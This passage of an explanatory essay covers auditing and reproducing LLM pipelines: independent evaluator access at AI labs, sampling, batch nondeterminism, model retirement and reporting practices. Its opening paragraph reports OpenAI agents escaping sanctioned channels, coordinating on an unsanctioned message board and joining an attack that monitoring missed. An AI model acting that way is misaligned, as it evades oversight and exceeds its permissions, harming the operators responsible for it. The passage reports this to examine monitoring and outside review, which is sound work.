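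This is the company's judgement about a test it did not run, but the scale of the activity makes it believable. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research. Around 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Few people could have read all of that as it happened, but an automated monitor could at least have raised an alarm. Davies and Bearman add that such a monitor works only while the reasoning text stays informative, which is less certain for OpenAI's newer models.

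A monitoring system needs someone responsible for deciding what an odd observation means, as well as someone to read the record. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, and that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. This warning came about two months before the company had to deal with a break-in.

Some records also need translating into plain language. Davies and Bearman mention a later OpenAI report about a misbehaving agent. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the extracts were hard to follow. Printing both is right because the interpretations could also be wrong.

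### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In both cases the company held the record and decided when to tell the public. A published system prompt would not have helped an outsider, because it contains only instructions and no record of what happened in a run. The main alternative so far is to let a few outsiders see the company's records under agreed terms.

METR's access has grown quickly. For an early review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received a version containing five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that ordinary users can't see, according to METR's *Frontier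 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced near-employee access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

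METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, is a good test of what readers gain from such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

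For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid sharing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the removal and to indicate whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

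A reader of the main assessment is like someone who has the falls summary and a list of the tables that the hospital won't release. The list is valuable because it shows which conclusions outsiders can't check. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. More readers would help most with evidence of this kind.

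The companies' reasons for these limits vary in strength. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Davies and Bearman quote it as saying that information about architecture carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks", although it would generally try to share such details if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said only that it may give evaluators raw reasoning text if that is proportionate to a specific purpose. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later tried and failed to reach its internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for the public, because the information a competitor would want may also be the evidence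 a reader needs.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement is close to worthless as a check because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic set out its terms a month later, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint, but not the risk of losing access, which a bank examiner with legal powers doesn't face. Anthropic concedes some of this in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledging that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

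Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises an objection that would apply even if the evaluator were perfectly independent. An auditor can verify a claim when people agree on how to test it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If the evidence stays private, the public has to rely on the evaluators' judgement, and other researchers can't use it to develop better standards. The falls pipeline is easier to check because any statistician who has the passage and the table will agree on which row is wrong. An assessment of a company's research speed can't be checked against a passage in this way, so the argument for letting many people read the evidence is stronger there. Anthropic also withheld the most in that area.

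## Why the same pipeline can give different results

An auditor can use the run record to establish what the falls pipeline did in March, but not whether it would do the same today. People use "reproducibility" for both questions, and also for whether somebody else would reach the same conclusion. A pipeline can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### Repeatability, replicability and auditability

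Repeatability means getting the same output when a run is repeated with the same inputs and set-up. Anyone who claims repeatability must define "same". Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, uses a strict definition in which every intermediate output must match byte for byte, even if someone restarts the pipeline halfway or feeds in the documents in another order.

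Replicability means that other people reach the same conclusion in a new run, perhaps with another model. The wording can differ as long as the claim that matters stays the same, for example, that the treatment appears to reduce falls. Auditability needs only the record of the original run.

| Property | A case that has only this one |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | A hospital runs the pipeline on its own server and gets the swapped table and the same wrong summary every time. It stores only the summary. Other teams reach the opposite conclusion. |
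| Replicability | Three hospitals use different models, get new wording on every run and store nothing. All of them conclude that the treatment appears to reduce falls. |
| Auditability | A hospital stored every prompt and output of the run with the swapped table. The provider has since retired the model, and other teams reach the opposite conclusion. |

Other authors define the terms differently. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, quote the definitions of the ACM, a computing society. Under these definitions, a result is reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if that team can obtain it with materials it develops itself. Angermeir and colleagues add that research communities use the two words inconsistently and sometimes in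 opposite senses.

When a pipeline's outputs vary between runs, the conclusion often stays the same. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports six runs of its main test with the temperature at zero. In three of the runs, the system answered 1,200, 1,199 and 1,210 of 1,540 questions correctly. The outputs differed, but all three scores support the same conclusion.

### Sampling and temperature

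The most familiar cause of variation is deliberate. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and it then draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With only two candidates, A and B, whose scores are a and b:

P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Suppose stage four has written "The treatment" and the next word is either "appears", with a score of 2, or "reduces", with a score of 1.

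| Temperature | "appears" | "reduces" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. At a temperature of 1, two runs make the same choice with probability 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61. If a summary contained ten independent choices like this, two runs would match on all ten in 0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.7% of cases.

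The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that sampling is repeatable at any temperature if the seed, model, input, settings and numerical environment all stay the same. Fixing the seed controls only the draws, so results can still differ if a web page changes between two searches or the provider runs the model on different hardware.

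Many users can't set the temperature to zero. Suzuki tested 14 commercial deployments, each one model accessed through one service. Eight rejected the setting. Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even where the setting works, the scores themselves can change slightly between runs. Computers store them with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

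(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000, and the same happens when the second 4 is added. In the second line, the two 4s first add up to 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores' last digits.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that generating text rarely involves operations that depend on which part finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gives exactly the same result every time. This mostly rules out a common explanation for varying results, that GPUs do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish.

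The order usually changes because of other users. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the long sums differently depending on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would produce the same answers. But the hospital can't control who else uses the service, so stage two may get slightly different scores at noon than at three in the morning.

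This rarely matters when one token is far ahead of the rest. When two are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, recorded such a case at the 280th step of an answer, where one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. Those two values are neighbours in the 16-bit number format the model used, so this was the smallest change possible. (The request was running alone, and the cause was a standard GPU routine that gave varying results. Batching adds to such variation but isn't the only source of it.)

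*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities change with the rest of the batch. For four models, the changes were significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for tokens near 0 or 1. If the number 12 has a probability near 1 in stage two, batching will probably never change it, but it is more likely to change the choice between "appears" and "reduces" in stage four. Batching also affects runs above temperature zero, because it changes the probabilities used to sample each token.

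### The Feynman experiment and its fix

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Differences at later tokens produced the rest of the 80 versions.

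The lab then replaced the routines that do the long sums with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the server slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first repeatable version took 55, and one with an improved routine took 42. Later measurements of batch-invariant routines vary a lot with the model and software. Suzuki found that they added 18% to the running time, while Qi and colleagues found that they more than doubled it.

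#### Checking afterwards: LLM-42

Batch-invariant routines slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this in SGLang, a program for serving models. With 11 ordinary requests, it produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the rate fell to 415. Their own method produced 911, because it does extra work only for the request that needs it:

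1. The server processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other requests.
2. It generates a few dozen tokens at normal speed, in a batch with everyone else's.
3. It recomputes those tokens together in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the next token from the recomputation, and discards the rest.
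5. It replaces the stored internal state with the recomputed one and returns to step 2.

This is practical because a model can check many tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one by one, and disagreements are rare. Even when every request had to be repeatable, the server regenerated at most 11% of its tokens. The tests used only one 8-billion-parameter model.

#### Fixing the shape: BlockLock

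BlockLock prevents the problem instead of correcting it. In its main version, the server puts each request in a row of fixed width, pads any unused space and always runs the same number of rows. The sums for the protected request then keep the same shape, and therefore the same order, even when other users' texts change.

Qi and colleagues found that with ordinary batching, only 52.59% of pairs of runs gave the same text when the other requests in the batch changed. With BlockLock, all pairs did. BlockLock increased running time by 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM, another widely used serving program.

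The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. Padding also wastes more time when requests vary a lot in length. On one realistic group of four requests, the method took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching. Qi and colleagues tested only dense models, which use the whole network for every token, so their tests don't cover models like the Qwen model in the Feynman experiment, which uses about a tenth of its network at a time.

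### What customers of commercial models get

These methods help people who run their own models. To find out what results other users get, Suzuki sent each of the 14 commercial deployments the same 70 prompts, five times a day on two consecutive days in October 2026. Each prompt contained a requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to decide whether the documents met the requirement, give a reason and quote its evidence.

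Every deployment varied, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one decision. These are some of the results for one day:

| Deployment | Decision changed | Different passages quoted | Any difference in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 of 70 | 11 of 70 | 31 of 70 |
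| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 of 70 | 11 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

Five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same prompt gave three different answers. The requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. One run cited a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". Another cited a different study in the same document and answered "Not satisfied". The other three answered "Cannot determine".

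Much of this variation is probably ordinary sampling, since most of the deployments didn't run at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature zero, but it was far more stable through Amazon's service than through Anthropic's own. A run record that names only the model therefore leaves out the service, which can affect the result. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a decision within a day but did change one or two from one day to the next, so a single day of testing would have made its decisions look stable.

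For comparison, Suzuki ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on his own server with batch-invariant routines, and all 700 outputs were identical. When he turned those routines off and sent eight requests at a time, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the decision varied on five. He didn't measure whether the decisions were correct. He works for the company that built the repeatable pipeline, and nobody outside it has repeated the work yet.

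### How a small difference spreads

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change everything after it. Gond and colleagues compared answers to requests run alone with answers to the same requests run in a busy batch. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for more than a few tokens in a row.

Repeated runs of an agent that takes many steps usually diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero delayed the split but didn't prevent it. Runs with DeepSWE-preview typically split at the 5th token at the model's default temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the split moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), small models acting as clinical agents placed different orders for the same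 patient on different runs. Under three of the four conditions tested, the runs typically split at the first step.

The falls pipeline could produce opposite conclusions from the same trial report. Suppose the report gives the result twice, and the abstract lists the treated group first while the results section lists the controls first. Stage one can copy either passage, and which one it copies may depend on a near-tie in probability between two possible first words. Stage two fills in the table's rows in the order the numbers appear, so the abstract leads to a correct table and the results section to one with the groups swapped. Although both passages are accurate, one run would produce the conclusion that the treatment reduces falls, and the other that it increases them.

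A difference in one stage can also disappear in a later one. If stage two words its reasoning differently but produces the same table, stage three receives the same input. Suzuki's full pipeline, which extracts text, finds relevant passages and then judges them, provides some evidence of this. When he moved it to another type of GPU, the retrieved passages changed in 126 of 776 cases, but the decision changed in only four of those. In the other 650 cases, the final stage received an identical prompt, and the decision changed in 30. So the last model call caused most of the changed decisions in this test.

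This variation can mislead someone who is testing what a stage contributes. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a pipeline that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, then runs other agents that cannot affect the ranking. When its developers removed these later agents one at a time, the share of patients with the right disease in first place still changed, once by 2.4 points. Each test had called the ranking stage again, at a temperature of 0.3. A developer who didn't know this might have concluded that the last agent, which only writes up the result, was making the ranking worse.

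When the hospital tests a change to stage four, it can avoid this mistake by reusing the stored comparison from stage three instead of rerunning the earlier stages. To find out how much the whole pipeline varies, it has to rerun everything several times.

Parts of a pipeline that aren't language models can also cause variation. When Suzuki rebuilt a standard search index from identical data, three of 33 searches returned different results.

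### Models that change or disappear

All of this assumes the model is still available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-examined his study from earlier that year. He had used one commercial service to ask eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, and had ranked the models by how consistently they gave the same list. He took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July, the service withdrew four of the eight models. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available.

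Nobody can now repeat the study as he ran it. The models were open, so someone with the weights could run them elsewhere, but the results might differ without the original service's hardware and settings.

Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so he could check his conclusions, and several did not hold. He recalculated the ranking thousands of times with different random selections of the prompts. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the recalculations, but the top two kept their places in only 68%. Using another reasonable rule to combine repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models. He also found that consistency was a poor guide to accuracy, since the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller one but less accurate.

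A provider may also update a model without changing its name, and Sarkar points out that from the outside this would look the same as ordinary variation. The hospital could rerun the pipeline on the same few trial reports every week to detect such changes, but it would first need to know how much the results normally vary.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for finding hazards in system designs that relies on a log, because providers don't guarantee identical outputs. By default, the log contains only a hash of each prompt and response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it almost certainly changes if the text does. The hospital could use the hash to confirm that a stored table is the original, but couldn't recover the table from it, so here too it would have to turn on storage of the full text.

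### What researchers publish

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce software engineering studies from two leading conferences in 2024. Of 85 papers that used language models, 69 used OpenAI's. Only 18 of those seemed to come with everything needed, and the team could run only five. They repeated most of the experiments 30 times and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of the reruns. They fully reproduced none of the five studies, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

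These failures varied in seriousness. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but no rerun got above 56%. The paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to choose one. In another study, adding information to the prompt had improved summaries of code in three programming languages. In the reruns it still helped with Java but made the results worse for Python and PHP, which changes the conclusion. The team failed to reproduce 21 of the 26 figures in a third study, but the reruns showed the same trends, so parts of its conclusion may hold.

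Most of the obstacles were ordinary ones, such as missing files and unspecified software versions. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies and were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models.

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, looked specifically at pipelines. They checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 for the details someone would need to repeat the evaluation. The table shows the share that fully reported each item, for pipelines that search a set of documents, agents that use tools, and chains of prompts:

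| Item | Document search | Agents | Prompt chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 72% | 64% | 69% |
| Settings of the model that judges the results | 59% | 42% | 53% |
| Intermediate outputs and steps | 18% | 29% | 21% |
| Seeds, sampling method and number of runs | 12% | 17% | 14% |

They also tried to reconstruct the setup of 20 evaluations from the papers and appendices alone, and succeeded with two. The test was strict because it excluded published code, which may have contained the missing details. It is unclear how two papers passed, since success required complete prompts and the breakdown lists none of the 20 as having them.

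Most authors in the larger sample published their prompts, but few published the intermediate outputs. Other researchers can use the prompts to attempt a new run, though even a small rewording may change the results. If the results differ, they can't tell at which stage the new run began to differ from the original unless they have the intermediate outputs.

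## Whether transparency and reproducibility conflict

Someone who has a paper's prompts can read exactly what the researchers asked for and still fail to get the same answers. It is tempting to conclude that the two goals work against each other. The argument goes like this:

1. Instructions in ordinary language are easy to read because they leave many details to the reader.
2. When the reader is a language model, the model has to fill in those details.
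3. It fills them in differently from one run or version to the next.
4. So the price of readable instructions is results that people can't reproduce.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), a proposal for building more predictable workflows, similarly calls natural-language instructions "inherently ambiguous". It recommends fixing the order of the steps in code and using the model only at set points.

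Stage two of the falls pipeline has a gap of this kind. Its prompt asks for a table of "patients and falls", but a trial might report that the 12 treated patients who fell had 19 falls between them. A nurse would probably know to count people, not falls. The model could use either number, and if it used 12 in March and 19 in June, the argument would hold for this prompt.

### The chemistry agent

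A common example is ChemCrow, an agent built by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) that runs on GPT-4 and can use chemistry software and a robotic laboratory. The supplement to their paper, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, describes a small test in which they gave ChemCrow the same task five times. It had to predict what a certain compound turns into with each of two catalysts, compare the products and explain the reactions.

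With the help of the tools, all five runs gave the right products, but two gave a wrong explanation. One product was CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1 in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The first two letters stand for carbon atoms joined by a single bond. In the two faulty runs, GPT-4 called the molecule a trans-alkene, which has a double bond, and so misstated the difference between the reactions.

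An August 2024 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *What is in your LLM-based framework?*, discussed this test. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs in Machine Learning*, the editorial used the test to show that language models make results less reproducible, because the products were right every time but the explanations differed. That description somewhat understates the problem, since two of the explanations contained a plain error.

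The test is weak evidence for the argument above. ChemCrow received the same prompt in all five runs, and the prompt named the compound and both catalysts. The model made its mistake on a SMILES string, which is exact, not on a vague instruction. A chemist could also find the mistake by comparing the string with the explanation, without running anything, so readable outputs helped in this case.

The editorial still supported openness. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it asked authors to name the model in the abstract, describe what the model does, provide prompts with some of the answers, and give the exact version and date of use. MCML (2026), a German research centre, describes similar aims for GUIDE-LLM, a reporting framework that its members helped develop and published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

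### Where the variation comes from

An instruction can be both readable and exact. "Count patients who fell at least once, not the number of falls" would close the gap in stage two, and anyone can understand it. Many readable prompts do leave details out, however. Yang and colleagues describe how developers usually start with a minimal prompt, expect the model to supply the rest from common sense, and add instructions when something goes wrong.

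How a model fills in details missing from a prompt changes from one version to the next. Yang and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

The evidence about repeated runs of one version is more mixed. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models write ten programs for each programming task with an ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory description. On average, the programs were 2.8 times as varied as those written from the original descriptions. Yet for 50% to 73% of the vague tasks in one set of beginners' problems, all ten programs behaved identically. One task in the original set was to find the largest value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the task's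 tests required the largest whole number.

The models produced the same wrong behaviour ten times out of ten on 23% to 55% of the vague tasks. Similarly, stage two might put 19 in the table on every run. The hospital's pipeline would then be repeatable even though its prompt is vague, and the consistent answers could make the prompt look clearer than it is.

Results can also vary for reasons unrelated to plain language:

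| What changes | Example in the falls pipeline | Is plain language responsible? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Another hospital writes its own prompt for stage two | Partly | Reuse the exact prompt, or test several wordings |
| Sampling | The model writes "reduces" instead of "appears to reduce" | No | Fix the random seed, or report many runs |
| Hosting | The provider processes the request in a larger batch | No | Run an open-weight model with batch-invariant software |
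| Retirement | The provider withdraws the model | No | Keep a copy of an open-weight model |

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the first three of these causes. They gave four models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, they compared pairs of answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question. Only one answer was right in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. Wording mattered more than sampling in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. With sampling turned off, repeated runs of one wording still disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the software that runs the models.

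Whether the prompt or repeated sampling accounts for more of the variation in outputs depends on what people measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of outputs, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For the amount of output the models produced, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation and repeated sampling for 34%.

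Publishing a pipeline's prompt makes its results easier to reproduce, because other people have a better chance of replicating the work with the original prompt than with one they wrote themselves. Wording can't explain why results change between runs of the same pipeline, since the pipeline sends the same wording every time.

The argument's conclusion is also false in general. Suzuki gave up some speed and some choice of models to get identical outputs, but he did not have to make his prompts less readable.

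### Five designs compared

The hospital could build its summariser in several ways. This comparison assumes that it keeps whatever records each design allows:

| Design | Readability | Repeatability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | Programmers can read every rule | High, with the same software and data | High, because an auditor can follow each step in the code |
| Fine-tuned classifier with fixed weights | People can read the training examples, but not the rule the model learned | High, with the same software and hardware | Limited, because the record links a report to a label with no steps between |
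| Prompts on a hosted model | Anyone can read the prompts and outputs, apart from text the provider adds | Low, and impossible once the provider retires the model | Good, but the auditor has to trust the provider about which model ran |
| The same prompts on open weights with deterministic inference | Anyone can read the prompts and outputs | High, with the same software and hardware | Good, and the auditor can confirm the outputs by rerunning the model |
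| Code that a model wrote and a person reviewed once | Anyone can read the request, and programmers can read the code | High, as with a conventional program | High, if the hospital keeps the version that the person reviewed |

The hosted and open-weight pipelines use the same prompts but differ greatly in repeatability, so the prompts can't cause the difference. The classifier is repeatable but hard to read. A repeatable system can also be wrong, like the program behind the retracted JAMA trial.

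Some differences come from habit. Yang and colleagues note that developers change prompts often and with little version control, although software teams usually track changes to their code. The hospital could track changes to its prompts the same way.

### When a model writes the code

Having a model write a program once seems to give the hospital the benefits of both plain-language requests and ordinary code. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that the code becomes the explanation, since an analyst can read, test and correct it. Any error after that is a programming error that someone can find and fix.

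*Compiled AI* (2026) applies the idea to business workflows. A model writes small functions inside tested templates, and the code is then checked for security, syntax, execution and accurate output. On tasks with only structured steps, the system completed 96% without calling a model at run time. After about 17 transactions, it had used fewer tokens in total than a model called for each transaction, and after 1,000 it had used 57 times fewer.

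Not every step can become code, because trial reports describe their groups in many ways. *Compiled AI* lets the code call a model for narrow tasks such as extracting facts from clinical notes. The falls pipeline would probably still need a model in stage two, where the swap happened.

The design also depends on the one review. Reading code takes time and skill, and many people would rather read a plain-language plan. AIRepr tests whether the plan is complete enough to stand in for the code. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, describe how it works:

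1. A model acting as the analyst receives a task and some data. It writes a workflow in ordinary language, then code that follows the workflow.
2. A model acting as the inspector receives the workflow and a few essentials, such as file names, but neither the task nor the analyst's code.
3. The inspector writes its own code from the workflow.
4. If both programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible, and a person can review the workflow instead of the code.

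The analyst writes its code from the task and the workflow, while the inspector writes code from the workflow alone. The workflow passes if both pieces of code give equivalent results, so it must contain every detail of the task that affects the answer.

The team tested five models on 1,032 data analysis tasks. Reproducible solutions were more often correct than irreproducible ones. On the hardest set of tasks, 55.2% of the workflows from OpenAI's o3-mini were reproducible at first. This rose to 60.3% when the prompt asked for a workflow that a person could follow without other information, and to 71.6% when o3-mini could revise its work after a failed inspection. These changes also tended to make the answers slightly more accurate. In this study, a more complete plain-language text was easier to reproduce, contrary to the claimed trade-off.

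But a reproducible workflow can still produce a wrong answer. Two experienced human analysts reached 66.5% accuracy on the same hard tasks, and 66.5% of their solutions were reproducible. o3-mini's best workflows were more reproducible than the analysts', but its answers were correct only about half as often, since no model exceeded 35.6% accuracy. On the easiest set of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model, with about 81% of answers correct, but only around half of its workflows were reproducible.

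Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake. The risk is probably greatest when both are the same model, as they were when GPT-4o was the analyst. Suppose a dataset labels the groups 1 and 2, and the workflow's only instruction is "compare group 1 with group 2". Both programs might treat group 1 as the treated patients when it contains the controls, and the workflow would pass. The hospital should therefore also run the code on a trial with a known answer.

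### Edits and withheld records

Human corrections can make a pipeline more accurate but less repeatable. Suppose a reviewer fixes the swapped table by hand and the hospital publishes the correct summary along with its prompts, model and settings. Anyone who reruns the pipeline from the trial report may get the swapped table again and reach the opposite conclusion. The hospital can prevent this by saving the edit as one of the run's inputs and applying it in every rerun. That makes the summary repeatable, but a team with a different reviewer could still miss the error.

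*A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes a pipeline that logs such decisions. Four commercial models read the documentation of 68 public collections of physiological recordings and suggested rules that a contactless bedside monitor might use to detect events such as seizures. The models produced 695 candidates, which the pipeline reduced to 436 distinct rules and then to 94 ready to build and test. One person reviewed all 436, and the log gives the time, the version of the review criteria and the category of reason for each decision. Paukstys accepts that an independent reviewer would strengthen the work, since nobody knows whether a second person would have made the same choices.

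Outsiders can't read that log. Paukstys founded the company that owns the rules, and he withholds the prompts, the models' full outputs, the rules themselves, the reviewer's reasons and the code. He publishes the methods, the number of rules at each step and a redacted sample record with hashes, which are useful only to someone who has the original files. He says this supports an audit of where the rules came from but does not let the public reproduce them. In practice, only people the company admits can carry out a full audit. Readers have reason to want more access, because a second AI check of 50 retained rules found about half needed a feasibility test or clarification.

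*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* provides a cleaned row of results for each call but leaves out the raw prompts, model responses and consumer complaints. Other researchers can recompute the published rates from these rows, but they can't check whether a row matches what the model wrote.

In both cases, withholding the prompts makes the work harder to read and harder to reproduce. Transparency and reproducibility therefore conflict with privacy or commercial secrecy rather than with each other. Law and ethics may require that patients' records stay private, whereas a company chooses to protect its product.

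Generated code can ease the privacy problem. *Metadata-Driven AI* describes a design in which the model never receives the data, so a hospital could publish its prompts without exposing any patient's information. This would not work when the model has to read patients' notes.

### What a published prompt proves about a closed model

Even a complete prompt may not explain a result if the model is closed, meaning that outsiders can use it but can't download its weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three problems:

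- **Versioning.** The model behind a name can change. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.
- **Credit assignment.** The product may include hidden instructions, filters, a search tool or other software, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the language model itself produced a behaviour.
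- **Information restriction.** Users usually get only text. They can't see how probable the model considered the other answers, or examine its internal states.

How much these problems matter depends on the claim. Applied to the falls pipeline, the team's framework looks like this:

| Claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has summarised a trial correctly at least once | Yes | Yes |
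| This summary matches this trial report | Yes, because a person can check it | Yes |
| The pipeline fills in 95% of tables correctly | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| One language model does this better than another | Only if the versions stay fixed and hidden software plays no part | Yes |
| A certain part of the network causes the swap | No | Sometimes, though researchers may also need the training data or code |

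The hospital can therefore use a closed model for summaries that its staff check against the source. These checks are not enough if it tells other hospitals that the pipeline is 95% accurate, because that is a prediction about future runs. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available and gives trustworthy assurances that it does both.

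They recommend open-weight models wherever possible and would let reviewers reject papers that draw unjustified conclusions from closed ones. This seems right for research about how models behave. They make an exception for studies of products people already use. A study of how patients respond to a popular chatbot has to use that chatbot, even if the company will change it next month.

### Whether fixed outputs hide too much

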